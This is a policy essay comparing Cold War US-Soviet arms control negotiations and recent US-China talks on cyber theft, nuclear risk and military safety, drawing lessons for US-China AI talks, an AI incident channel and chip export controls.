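Even so, many American officials have credited those later agreements to American strength, and historians still disagree about it. Five cases between 1946 and 1987 are useful evidence because archives and treaty texts show fairly clearly who raised the subject, who was ahead and how long agreement took.

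### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The Americans raised the control of atomic weapons a few months after they used them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In November 1945 they agreed on an approach with Britain and Canada, and in December the secretary of state, James Byrnes, took it to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, but surprised Byrnes by accepting a United Nations commission on the subject. They insisted only that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because they had a veto there.

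Byrnes had earlier taken a harder line. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that he turned to cooperation after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets, even though the US had a complete monopoly on it.

Dean Acheson, who later called for "situations of strength" before any talks, chaired the committee that drafted the American plan. Its consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would take over every atomic activity with a military use. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto and presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946.

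The order of the steps was a large part of the trouble, because each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to an international survey at the start, while the United States gave up little until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process halfway with its bombs intact. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then discuss enforcement.

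*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes Soviet documents that make it hard to believe a different order would have been enough. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". That month a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies".

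The Soviet position moved a little. A scientific adviser complained to Molotov that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Holloway doubts that this meant the Soviets expected or even wanted an agreement. On 31 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

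Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise find more than enough causes for the failure to reach an agreement, including disputes around the world unrelated to atomic energy. They add that by mid-1946 Washington was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The case is therefore not proof that the American lead prevented an agreement.

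The early US–Soviet talks on atomic weapons show that even a very large lead can fail to produce an agreement. Two senior American science advisers warned in September 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. Stalin expected the Soviet Union to do so, and it tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. A government that expects to catch up has good reason to attend the talks, learn what it can and refuse any limit that would take effect before it draws level.

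### The hotline and the partial test ban, 1963

The hotline grew out of proposals by both governments. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954. Early in 1962 both governments gave a committee of 18 nations in Geneva draft disarmament treaties that included rapid communication between heads of state, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*. That October the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. For almost two weeks President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to avoid a war by exchanging messages that could take hours to arrive.

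Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, their negotiators in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Each government took responsibility for its own end of the line and for getting messages promptly to its leader. An annex set out the cable's routing, a backup radio circuit, the equipment and the division of costs, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped broader agreements would follow.

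Washington used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to keep the Soviets from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. It was used again during the 1973 war. The two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

The hotline is the closest Cold War parallel to the AI incident channel. It limited no weapons and exposed no secrets, so the side that was ahead and the side that was behind gave up about the same by agreeing to it. The signed text also specified what technicians had to build. The AI channel is harder to design because the two sides must agree on what counts as an incident, while the hotline carried whatever the two leaders chose to say.

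American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a test ban in Geneva since 1958, but had got stuck on how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow. They took less than two weeks, and the three governments signed a treaty on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect with their own instruments. It did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspections.

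Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, writes in AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that the Cuban missile crisis deeply shook both leaders and first pushed them toward real nuclear arms control. The timing supports her account. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons both before and after the crisis, so its lead cannot explain why the two countries reached two agreements in the summer of 1963 and none in the summer of 1962.

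A believer in negotiating from strength could argue that Khrushchev learned from the crisis how weak his position was. That may well be part of the explanation, since both sides in a confrontation learn about the balance of power as well as the danger. But if Soviet leaders learned that they were weak, they did not accept it and spent the rest of the decade building missiles.

Earlier negotiations also helped the two governments act on their fear. Proposals for a direct line were already under discussion in Geneva, and five years of talks had shown exactly which part of a test ban was hard to agree on. After a first serious AI accident, governments could probably act much faster if they had already settled their definitions.

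### Missile defence, from Glassboro to the ABM Treaty, 1967–72

An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor that destroys incoming warheads. If one country builds enough of them, its rival may fear losing the ability to retaliate, and so build more missiles to get through. Limiting defences can therefore slow a race in offensive weapons, though many people found the idea perverse when they first heard it.

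In January 1967, President Johnson proposed to the Soviet Union that both countries freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defence, according to *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025). The United States was well ahead in offensive weapons, but the Soviet Union was catching up. The Soviets were also building a missile defence around Moscow, while the Americans had deployed none.

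Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. The State Department's summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, records that Johnson asked more than once when and where his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin avoided setting a date. He replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension and that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defensive ones. He wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

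At lunch, McNamara explained the dangers of missile defence to a "bemused" Kosygin, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021). Gromyko replied that the Soviet Union needed defences to protect itself from American missiles, Time magazine reported.

Cooper thinks the Soviets refused because a freeze would have made a temporary disadvantage permanent and cancelled their lead in defences. He quotes the historian James Cameron, who says Johnson's proposal was meant to preserve "American nuclear dominance". This is plausible, but Read's summary complicates it. Kosygin objected to discussing defences alone, Johnson told him that the Americans had meant offensive weapons too, and Kosygin then raised Vietnam instead. Kosygin also offered to return with a team of experts if Johnson was serious about disarmament. Read apparently wrote the summary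 eight months later, after American officials had discussed what Kosygin had agreed to.

After Glassboro, the Johnson administration went ahead with a limited missile defence called Sentinel and with MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads aimed at different targets. In 1968 Moscow agreed to talks. Johnson hoped to open them at a summit but dropped the plan after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August. The State Department's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968* documents this effort. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, began in Helsinki in November 1969, under President Nixon.

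By then Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites that would mainly protect American missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw Safeguard as a bargaining chip to win limits on Soviet missiles. They nearly lost it in August 1969, when the Senate split 50–50 on the funding and the vice-president had to break the tie.

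In April 1970 the Americans offered, as one option, to limit each country to a single site around its capital. Burr thinks the White House may have expected a refusal, which would have helped it get Congress to approve more Safeguard sites. The Soviets showed interest at once. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, worried that if this leaked it would have a "serious impact on the Safeguard debate in Congress".

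Laird's own position had changed for a reason that fits poorly with the idea of negotiating from strength. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer explains that Laird and his deputy believed America had better technology and could eventually build the better defence. But they saw that Congress would not pay for it soon, so they wanted a treaty to limit the Soviets to the small number of sites that Congress would allow the United States.

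When Congress seemed more willing to pay, the American side tried to use its expected advantage to get better terms. In 1971 it demanded four missile-defense sites for every Soviet one, then came down to two for one. The argument took up most of a year, and Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept nothing less than equal numbers. The treaty that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each side two sites, and they cut that to one in 1974. The American site closed soon afterwards because Congress no longer wanted it.

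Cooper sees the treaty as a success for leverage because the Soviets refused to discuss missile defence in 1967 but signed limits on it five years later, after the Americans had started building their own defences. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, is sceptical, noting that Soviet leaders could see how little support Safeguard had and may have had their own doubts about the cost and the technology. The CIA reported in August 1970 that Moscow had scaled back its defences, probably because it recognised that a determined attack would overwhelm them.

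The dates favour a compromise between the two. Moscow agreed to talks after the Sentinel decision but before Safeguard existed, so the American programme may have helped bring the Soviets to the table. It is less likely to have shaped the treaty's terms, because the Soviets accepted a very low limit almost as soon as they heard it, and the Americans tried and failed to get better than equal terms.

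Nixon and Kissinger also hoped to trade progress in SALT for Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East, but Burr says this fell short. Kosygin had tried the same tactic on the United States at Glassboro, where he put Vietnam ahead of missiles. Linking the subjects delayed the arms talks without getting either government what it wanted on the other issues.

Equal limits did not end the competition. Maurer's book *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) argues that American leaders used SALT to steer the race toward areas where they had an advantage. The ABM Treaty let them continue research and included a right to withdraw, which President George W. Bush used three decades later. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, argues that the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles spurred the arms race and led to a large build-up. That agreement did not restrict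 MIRVs, which the Americans had deployed in 1970, about five years before the Soviets could. Kissinger had opposed a ban on them.

### Intermediate-range missiles, 1979–87

This time the Soviet Union was ahead. In 1976 it began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO had nothing comparable in Europe that could hit Soviet territory. West German leaders in particular feared that an American president might not risk American cities to answer a strike on theirs.

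On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to place almost 600 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviets rejected talks at first but relented within a year, and formal US–Soviet negotiations began in late 1981. President Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the Soviets would scrap all their intermediate-range missiles and NATO would cancel its deployment. The Soviets wanted to count British, French and other Western forces, or to freeze numbers at a point where only they had the missiles.

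Moscow also encouraged the large protest movement in Western Europe. When the American missiles began to arrive anyway in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out, and it left the talks on long-range weapons too.

In January 1985 Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and George Shultz, the American secretary of state, agreed to restart arms talks. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March. Between October 1986 and June 1987 his position shifted in stages from removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe to banning them worldwide. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which both countries agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the Americans 846. Both countries accepted inspectors at their bases and factories.

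Cooper interviewed several American officials who had worked on the talks, and they were sure that the deployment had brought the Soviets back. One said that the Soviets "wouldn't have done it otherwise". These officials were judging Soviet motives from memory, and Cooper himself calls the evidence circumstantial. But he rightly points out that the Soviets agreed to return two months before Gorbachev took over, so Gorbachev cannot be the reason they returned.

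Woolf also makes a good point about the dates. The missiles' arrival ended the negotiations under the old Soviet leadership, and Moscow made its important concessions only after Gorbachev had been in power for more than a year. Both explanations can be right if the missiles brought Moscow back to the talks and Gorbachev decided what to do there. He would have had little to gain from destroying his own missiles if the American ones hadn't been there. Under a different Soviet leader, the two sides might have settled for much less or kept arguing.

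*Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by the Russian arms control specialist Pavel Podvig, describes the broader view that American programmes influenced Soviet policy but the Soviet system changed for internal reasons. Cooper replies that the burden of the arms race may have helped bring a reformer to power. That could be true, but it would be very hard to show.

### Which explanation fits which case

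| Case | Who raised it | Who was ahead | What forced it | Forum | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States, with Britain and Canada | United States, with a monopoly | Hiroshima | UN commission | Vote after a year | No agreement |
| Hotline | Both, in drafts of 1962 | United States | Cuban missile crisis | 18-nation committee in Geneva | 8 months after the crisis | A line that both sides used |
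| Partial test ban | Several governments in the 1950s | United States | Cuban missile crisis | Geneva, then Moscow | Nearly 5 years, the last 9 months after the crisis | Ban on all but underground tests |
| Missile defence | United States | United States in offensive weapons; disputed in defences | No single event | Summit, then SALT | Just over 5 years | Equal low limits |
| Intermediate-range missiles | NATO | Soviet Union | SS-20s, then the American deployment | Bilateral talks | 8 years | Both sides gave up all of them |

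Fear of war best explains 1963, but no single crisis explains the ABM Treaty, where cost mattered to both sides. Johnson wanted to avoid paying for a missile-defence race during the Vietnam War, and the chief American negotiator on long-range weapons told Cooper that his Soviet counterpart had privately admitted to economic worries. A change of leader was the most important factor in 1987.

The approach of parity explains more of the record than any of these. The treaties that limited weapons set equal limits for both sides, and a side that was behind refused any freeze that would have kept it behind. Cooper's best evidence is that the two governments swapped positions. In the late 1960s the Americans were ahead and wanted a freeze, while the Soviets wanted equal cuts. By the early 1980s the Soviets had pulled ahead in numbers and favoured a freeze, while Reagan wanted equal cuts.

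Equal limits can favor one side. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study by Cameron, argues that the reductions Reagan and his successor negotiated at the end of the Cold War laid the basis for American military primacy. Washington could accept the same number of missiles as Moscow because it expected to do better in areas the treaties did not limit. Two countries might similarly accept the same limit on the largest AI training runs while one had far more computing power for everything else.

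American strength does seem to have helped, but in the cases Cooper relies on, Washington was mostly closing a gap, and it was prepared to limit or destroy the weapons it had built to close it. Cooper, the strongest recent advocate of leverage, recommends the same approach today and warns that a bid for nuclear superiority would all but rule out arms control. His cases and his warning count against the idea that widening a lead will make a rival accept limits. They give more support to building up an advantage in order to trade it, as Goldstein and Salib propose for AI.

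Higher military spending did not reliably bring results sooner. Woolf notes that American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, but the talks on long-range weapons made no progress while budgets were climbing, and took nine years in all. She accepts one clear example of negotiating from strength, START II, which the United States signed with a nearly bankrupt Russia in January 1993 after less than a year of talks. The treaty banned the land-based missiles with multiple warheads on which Russia relied most, but it never entered into force.

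The hotline does not fit the pattern of parity. The Americans were far ahead, but this did not matter to either side because the agreement did not affect the balance of forces. The hotline is therefore a precedent for the AI incident channel, but not for limits on frontier models.

### Few cases, and weapons that inspectors could count

Five cases are too few to separate causes that tended to occur together. The cases are also famous, and famous cases are usually ones that produced a result. With MIRVs, the United States had a clear lead and the Soviets had good reason to worry, but SALT produced no limit because the United States did not want one. Anyone who studies only signed treaties will miss cases like this and overestimate how often a lead brings agreement.

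The evidence is also lopsided, because historians know much more about what American officials thought than about what Soviet leaders thought, and American papers naturally give more prominence to American strength. Zaidi and Dafoe give a similar warning about the Baruch Plan, which they treat as a single case whose outcome a large enough shock might have changed.

The limits the two superpowers agreed on depended heavily on what each could observe. Instruments abroad could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere, and satellites could photograph the large radars and launch sites of a missile defence. Mobile missiles were harder to track, and the INF Treaty needed inspectors, whom the Soviets had refused to admit until Gorbachev. The closest AI equivalent of a missile silo is a data centre, but satellite images do not show what the computers inside are doing.

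Slow negotiations would also be a bigger problem for AI. Just over five years passed between Johnson's proposal and the ABM Treaty. At the recent rate of improvement, Nvidia's data-centre chips would become about 13 times as fast in that time, and a limit negotiators defined at the start would be badly out of date by the end. Another difference is that private companies build AI models, whereas governments owned the missiles and could order their destruction.

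Parity may also be less reassuring in AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so both superpowers could eventually stop building them without losing much security. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Americans and Soviets gave up their intermediate-range missiles knowing that they could still destroy each other with long-range ones.

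## What happened to earlier US–China talks on cyber, nuclear and military risks

The United States and China have held separate talks on hacking, nuclear weapons and accidents between their armed forces, and since 2014 China has broken off each of them at least once. The talks on cyber theft are the closest precedent for AI because Washington had to persuade Beijing to discuss a technology that was new to their agenda. Washington eventually got a written promise, and the evidence about what happened afterwards is unusually good.

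### A working group on hacking, 2013–14

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a unit of the Chinese army had been stealing companies' secrets for years. China's foreign ministry called such accusations irresponsible. In April, Secretary of State John Kerry announced during a visit to China that the two governments would set up a working group on cybersecurity.

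Washington asked for the cybersecurity talks because it wanted China to stop stealing commercial secrets to help its economy, according to China Business Review's *The first US-China cybersecurity working group meets next week*. American officials regarded spying on governments and armies, by contrast, as routine.

Civilian and military officials from both countries held the group's first meeting in Washington that July. The Arms Control Association (2013) reported that an American official called the meeting constructive and that the two sides agreed to meet again by the end of the year. By then Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked documents about America's own surveillance. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking, says the leaks shifted public attention to American operations and made any leverage Washington had harder to use. The United States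 was probably better at hacking than any other country, and the evidence of that lead weakened its position in these talks.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with stealing secrets from American companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. It had never before charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. China suspended the cyber working group the same day, and its foreign ministry said the charges rested on "deliberately fabricated facts" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014). Ministry spokesman Qin Gang blamed the suspension on America's "lack of sincerity" about solving the problem through dialogue (Xinhua, *China suspends cyber working group activities with US*, 2014). He also called China a victim of severe American cybertheft and surveillance (DW, *China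 summons US ambassador*).

### The threat of sanctions and the agreement of 2015

A year later, in June 2015, the two governments' annual economic and strategic dialogue ended with 127 listed outcomes, none of them a cyber agreement (Segal, 2015, *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?*). The two governments reached a cyber agreement three months later.

In April, President Obama had signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers, including people who stole trade secrets. At the end of August, news reports said the administration was drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi was due at the White House the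 following week and had already sent his senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

On 25 September 2015 the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies an advantage. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also describes a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline for complaints that lower officials could not settle. Police, intelligence and justice officials who dealt with hacking would also take part in the dialogue. Ministers would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations. Each government could count its unanswered requests, even though it could not verify that the other had stopped stealing.

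Both countries promised not to steal for commercial gain, which each said it had never done. The wording let both presidents sign without admitting anything, and it left both countries free to spy for military and political reasons. "Are words followed by action?" Obama asked at the news conference, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

The timing is good evidence that the threat of sanctions mattered. Washington had complained for more than two years, and it got a promise within a month of the first reports that it was preparing sanctions. But Xi also wanted a dignified state visit, which sanctions in the same week would have spoiled, so the threat might have achieved less if no visit had been planned.

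This case supports the use of leverage, but it offers little evidence that a technological lead helps. America's skill at hacking had not persuaded Beijing. Instead, the administration found a penalty it could impose on particular companies or drop, and asked in return for something China could do without losing face.

### Whether China kept the promise

FireEye looked for an effect by reviewing 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Using its investigations for clients and data from its security products, it counted 262 networks that the groups had broken into from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations and 80 elsewhere.

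FireEye found that break-ins fell by 90 per cent in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), which also quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. It may have helped to keep the numbers down afterwards, but FireEye's study cannot show what would have happened without it.

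FireEye gives three other causes: Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers, and pressure from the US government. The decline began within weeks of the charges against the five officers, which suggests they had some effect. But Xi had taken personal charge of internet security policy that February and was cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. If some army hackers were stealing secrets as a sideline, he had his own reasons to stop them. Sanger (2016) reported in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye.

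The dates are awkward for anyone who measures success by whether talks continue. China had suspended the working group, and the hacking fell anyway.

FireEye also could count only the break-ins it detected. MIT Technology Review reported that many specialists thought the hackers had become stealthier and more selective. One of them, Greg Austin, described a move from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. Theft by Chinese hackers may therefore have fallen by less than the 90 per cent drop in detected break-ins.

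The break-ins also continued, with 13 of the groups entering corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Whether they broke the agreement depends on why they did it, which outsiders can rarely tell. Navigation software, for example, is useful to both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer. In one of FireEye's cases, a group entered an American software company in 2014 and packaged files about navigation projects, probably to steal them. Early in 2016 it returned and looked at files on the same project, but FireEye did not see it take any. This might be an example of compliance, but it is a single case.

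The ministerial dialogue met three times before Obama left office. The first Trump administration held one round of a successor dialogue, in October 2017, and then let it lapse. At that meeting both sides said they would keep to the 2015 promise. In a March 2018 report that the administration used to justify tariffs, the US trade representative accused China of continuing to steal secrets by hacking. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two more Chinese men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and officials said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of inventing facts and said the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

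China probably broke its promise, after a period of at least partial restraint. American officials had an interest in saying so during a trade war, but Britain and other allies, which were not part of the tariff dispute, publicly blamed the same hackers. By then the threat behind the agreement had lost much of its force, because Washington was imposing tariffs on China anyway.

### Talks that China suspended over Taiwan

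China suspended the cyber group because of a dispute about hacking. In its later suspensions, it stopped talks on one subject to protest about another.

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, saying she had ignored its strong opposition to the visit. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks between defence policy officials, and regular meetings between the two countries' navies and air forces on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

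The nuclear talks stopped after one round. Officials from the State Department and China's foreign ministry met in Washington on 6 November 2023, in the first such consultations in almost five years. In the following months, American officials said China had given no substantive answer to their proposals for reducing risks. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it was postponing further consultations. It said repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had spoiled the political atmosphere and that the United States was entirely responsible. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States.

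China may have been sincere in saying it stopped the talks over Taiwan, but it had shown little interest in them beforehand. It also has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and has long argued that countries with much larger arsenals should cut them first.

| What stopped | When | China's stated reason | When it came back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber working group | May 2014 | Indictment of five officers | December 2015, as a ministerial dialogue | 18 months |
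| Climate talks | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Cooperation on drugs | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | November 2023 | 15 months |
| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Maritime safety talks | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Regional commanders' talks | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | September 2024 | 25 months |
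| Nuclear consultations | July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | No bilateral round by early December 2026 | More than 28 months |

Most of these channels resumed after the two presidents met. At Bali in November 2022, Biden and Xi agreed to restart climate talks, and at Woodside a year later they agreed to restart military talks and cooperation on drugs. Officials seem to have had little power to restart the channels on their own. But the defence talks broke down again in November 2024, when China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart. This was the first such breakdown in a year, according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. China again blamed American conduct over Taiwan.

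That refusal came only days after Biden and Xi issued their statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima. The presidents were able to make a narrow promise while the nuclear officials were not talking and the defence ministers would not meet.

### Calls that nobody took

A crisis line can also fail without either government suspending it. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer the phone. The two militaries set up a hotline in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior Asia official, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used it, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

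In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather research airship that the wind had blown off course. The United States said it was spying. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry declined. Five days later it said it had refused because the United States had attacked a civilian airship and had not created a proper atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. Austin did not have a substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024.

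The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 is a useful comparison for an AI incident. It was uncrewed, and China said it had entered by accident, while the United States suspected spying. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak during the episode, when an explanation might have helped. The Pentagon later concluded that the balloon had not collected intelligence while it was over the United States.

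Diplomats did better at staying in contact. Blinken and Wang Yi spoke by telephone the day before the shootdown, although Washington, too, called off a meeting when Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. Their call gives some support to the proposal to run the AI incident channel through civilian agencies.

Chinese officials and scholars have often argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. On that view, China can make American patrols feel more dangerous by refusing calls. The argument does not apply well to AI accidents, because Beijing would have no reason to discourage an American company from warning it that an AI agent was loose in a Chinese network.

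### Nuclear and military talks after the summits of 2026

Military contacts have improved since September. At the Washington summit the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed further channels (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The meeting was only the group's fourth since it began in 2020, although the Pentagon describes the group as annual. By early December, neither government had announced that the memorandum was signed.

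The maritime safety talks that China had cancelled in 2022 were also running normally again. The two militaries held them in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and set the agenda for a working group in 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps for managing those risks or limiting arsenals. Their statement also contains no timetable. The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear instructions to begin such dialogues, would be a significant outcome. The leaders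 made the commitment but have not published any instructions.

Xi may have softened China's position slightly. His published statement left out China's usual condition that America and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. But Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether America would give up 2,000 of its own. America's large lead in warheads has not persuaded China to accept a limit that would keep it behind. The Soviet Union, which was also behind, refused such a limit in 1967.

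Chinese and American officials also met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. The formal consultations remained suspended, but some of their work continued in these meetings.

### When threats and suspensions worked

China's suspensions did not stop American arms sales to Taiwan under Biden, but they may be having more effect under Trump. After Washington announced an $11 billion arms package in December 2025, the largest ever, Beijing held up a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, according to Sing Tao Daily. It did not cancel Trump's visit in May. In September it warned that it would call off Xi's trip to Washington if the administration approved another package first, according to several unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves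 new arms sales* (2026).

The administration approved nothing, and a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was still stalled after the summit, according to *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (Wu, 2026). Trump had already put the package on hold in May, so the September warning cannot explain the whole delay, but it gave him a reason to keep waiting. The AI dialogue came out of the summit he was protecting, so its survival already depended indirectly on Taiwan.

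The pattern suggests that Beijing suspends talks it thinks matter more to Washington than to Beijing. The talks it suspended in 2022 included those on drugs, climate and military safety, all American priorities, but not trade. Colby's trip did not go ahead because of the largest arms package ever, but the presidents kept meeting. Suspending talks lets China show anger while giving up little that it wants, and it can restore the channel later as a concession.

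By this reasoning, running the AI talks through the trade negotiators gives the talks some protection in a dispute over Taiwan, because China would have to interrupt business that matters to it to suspend them. China could give up an incident channel staffed by the two militaries much more easily.

American threats have a mixed record. The 2014 charges ended a working group, but they may have reduced the hacking. The 2015 threat of sanctions helped win an agreement, partly because Obama could drop the threat once Xi agreed. Washington had nothing similar to offer in the nuclear talks, unless it was willing to bargain over Taiwan or its own arsenal.

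A 20-month break like the one in the maritime safety talks would harm the AI dialogue more, because AI models change far faster than ships and aircraft.

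## What export controls did to the AI talks

If pressure makes Beijing more willing to negotiate, AI meetings should follow soon after new American restrictions. If it makes Beijing less willing, Beijing should postpone or cancel meetings after new restrictions, and talks should come more easily after Washington loosens its rules. The table lists the main American moves since 2022 and the next time the two governments discussed AI after each one, at a summit or in separate talks.

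| Date | American move | China's answer | Did China tie AI talks to chips? | Next bilateral discussion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the best AI chips and many chipmaking tools | Protests; complains to the World Trade Organization | No AI talks existed | Woodside, 13 months later |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits | Protests; requires export licences for graphite | No known link | Woodside, 29 days later; went ahead |
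| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists about 140 more organisations | Bans exports of three metals to the US | No known link | Beijing, 17 months later; the promised second round never met |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Protests | No AI talks under way | Beijing, 13 months later |
| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Questions Nvidia about the chip's security | No AI talks under way | Beijing, 10 months later |
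| January 2026 | Agrees to consider sales of H200-class chips case by case | Blocks the chips at customs | No known link | Beijing, 4 months later; went ahead |
| 8 September 2026 | Accuses six Chinese companies of distillation | Threatens countermeasures | Mentioned both, set no condition | New York, 12 days later; went ahead |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips abroad | Threatens countermeasures | No | Shenzhen, 3 days later; went ahead |

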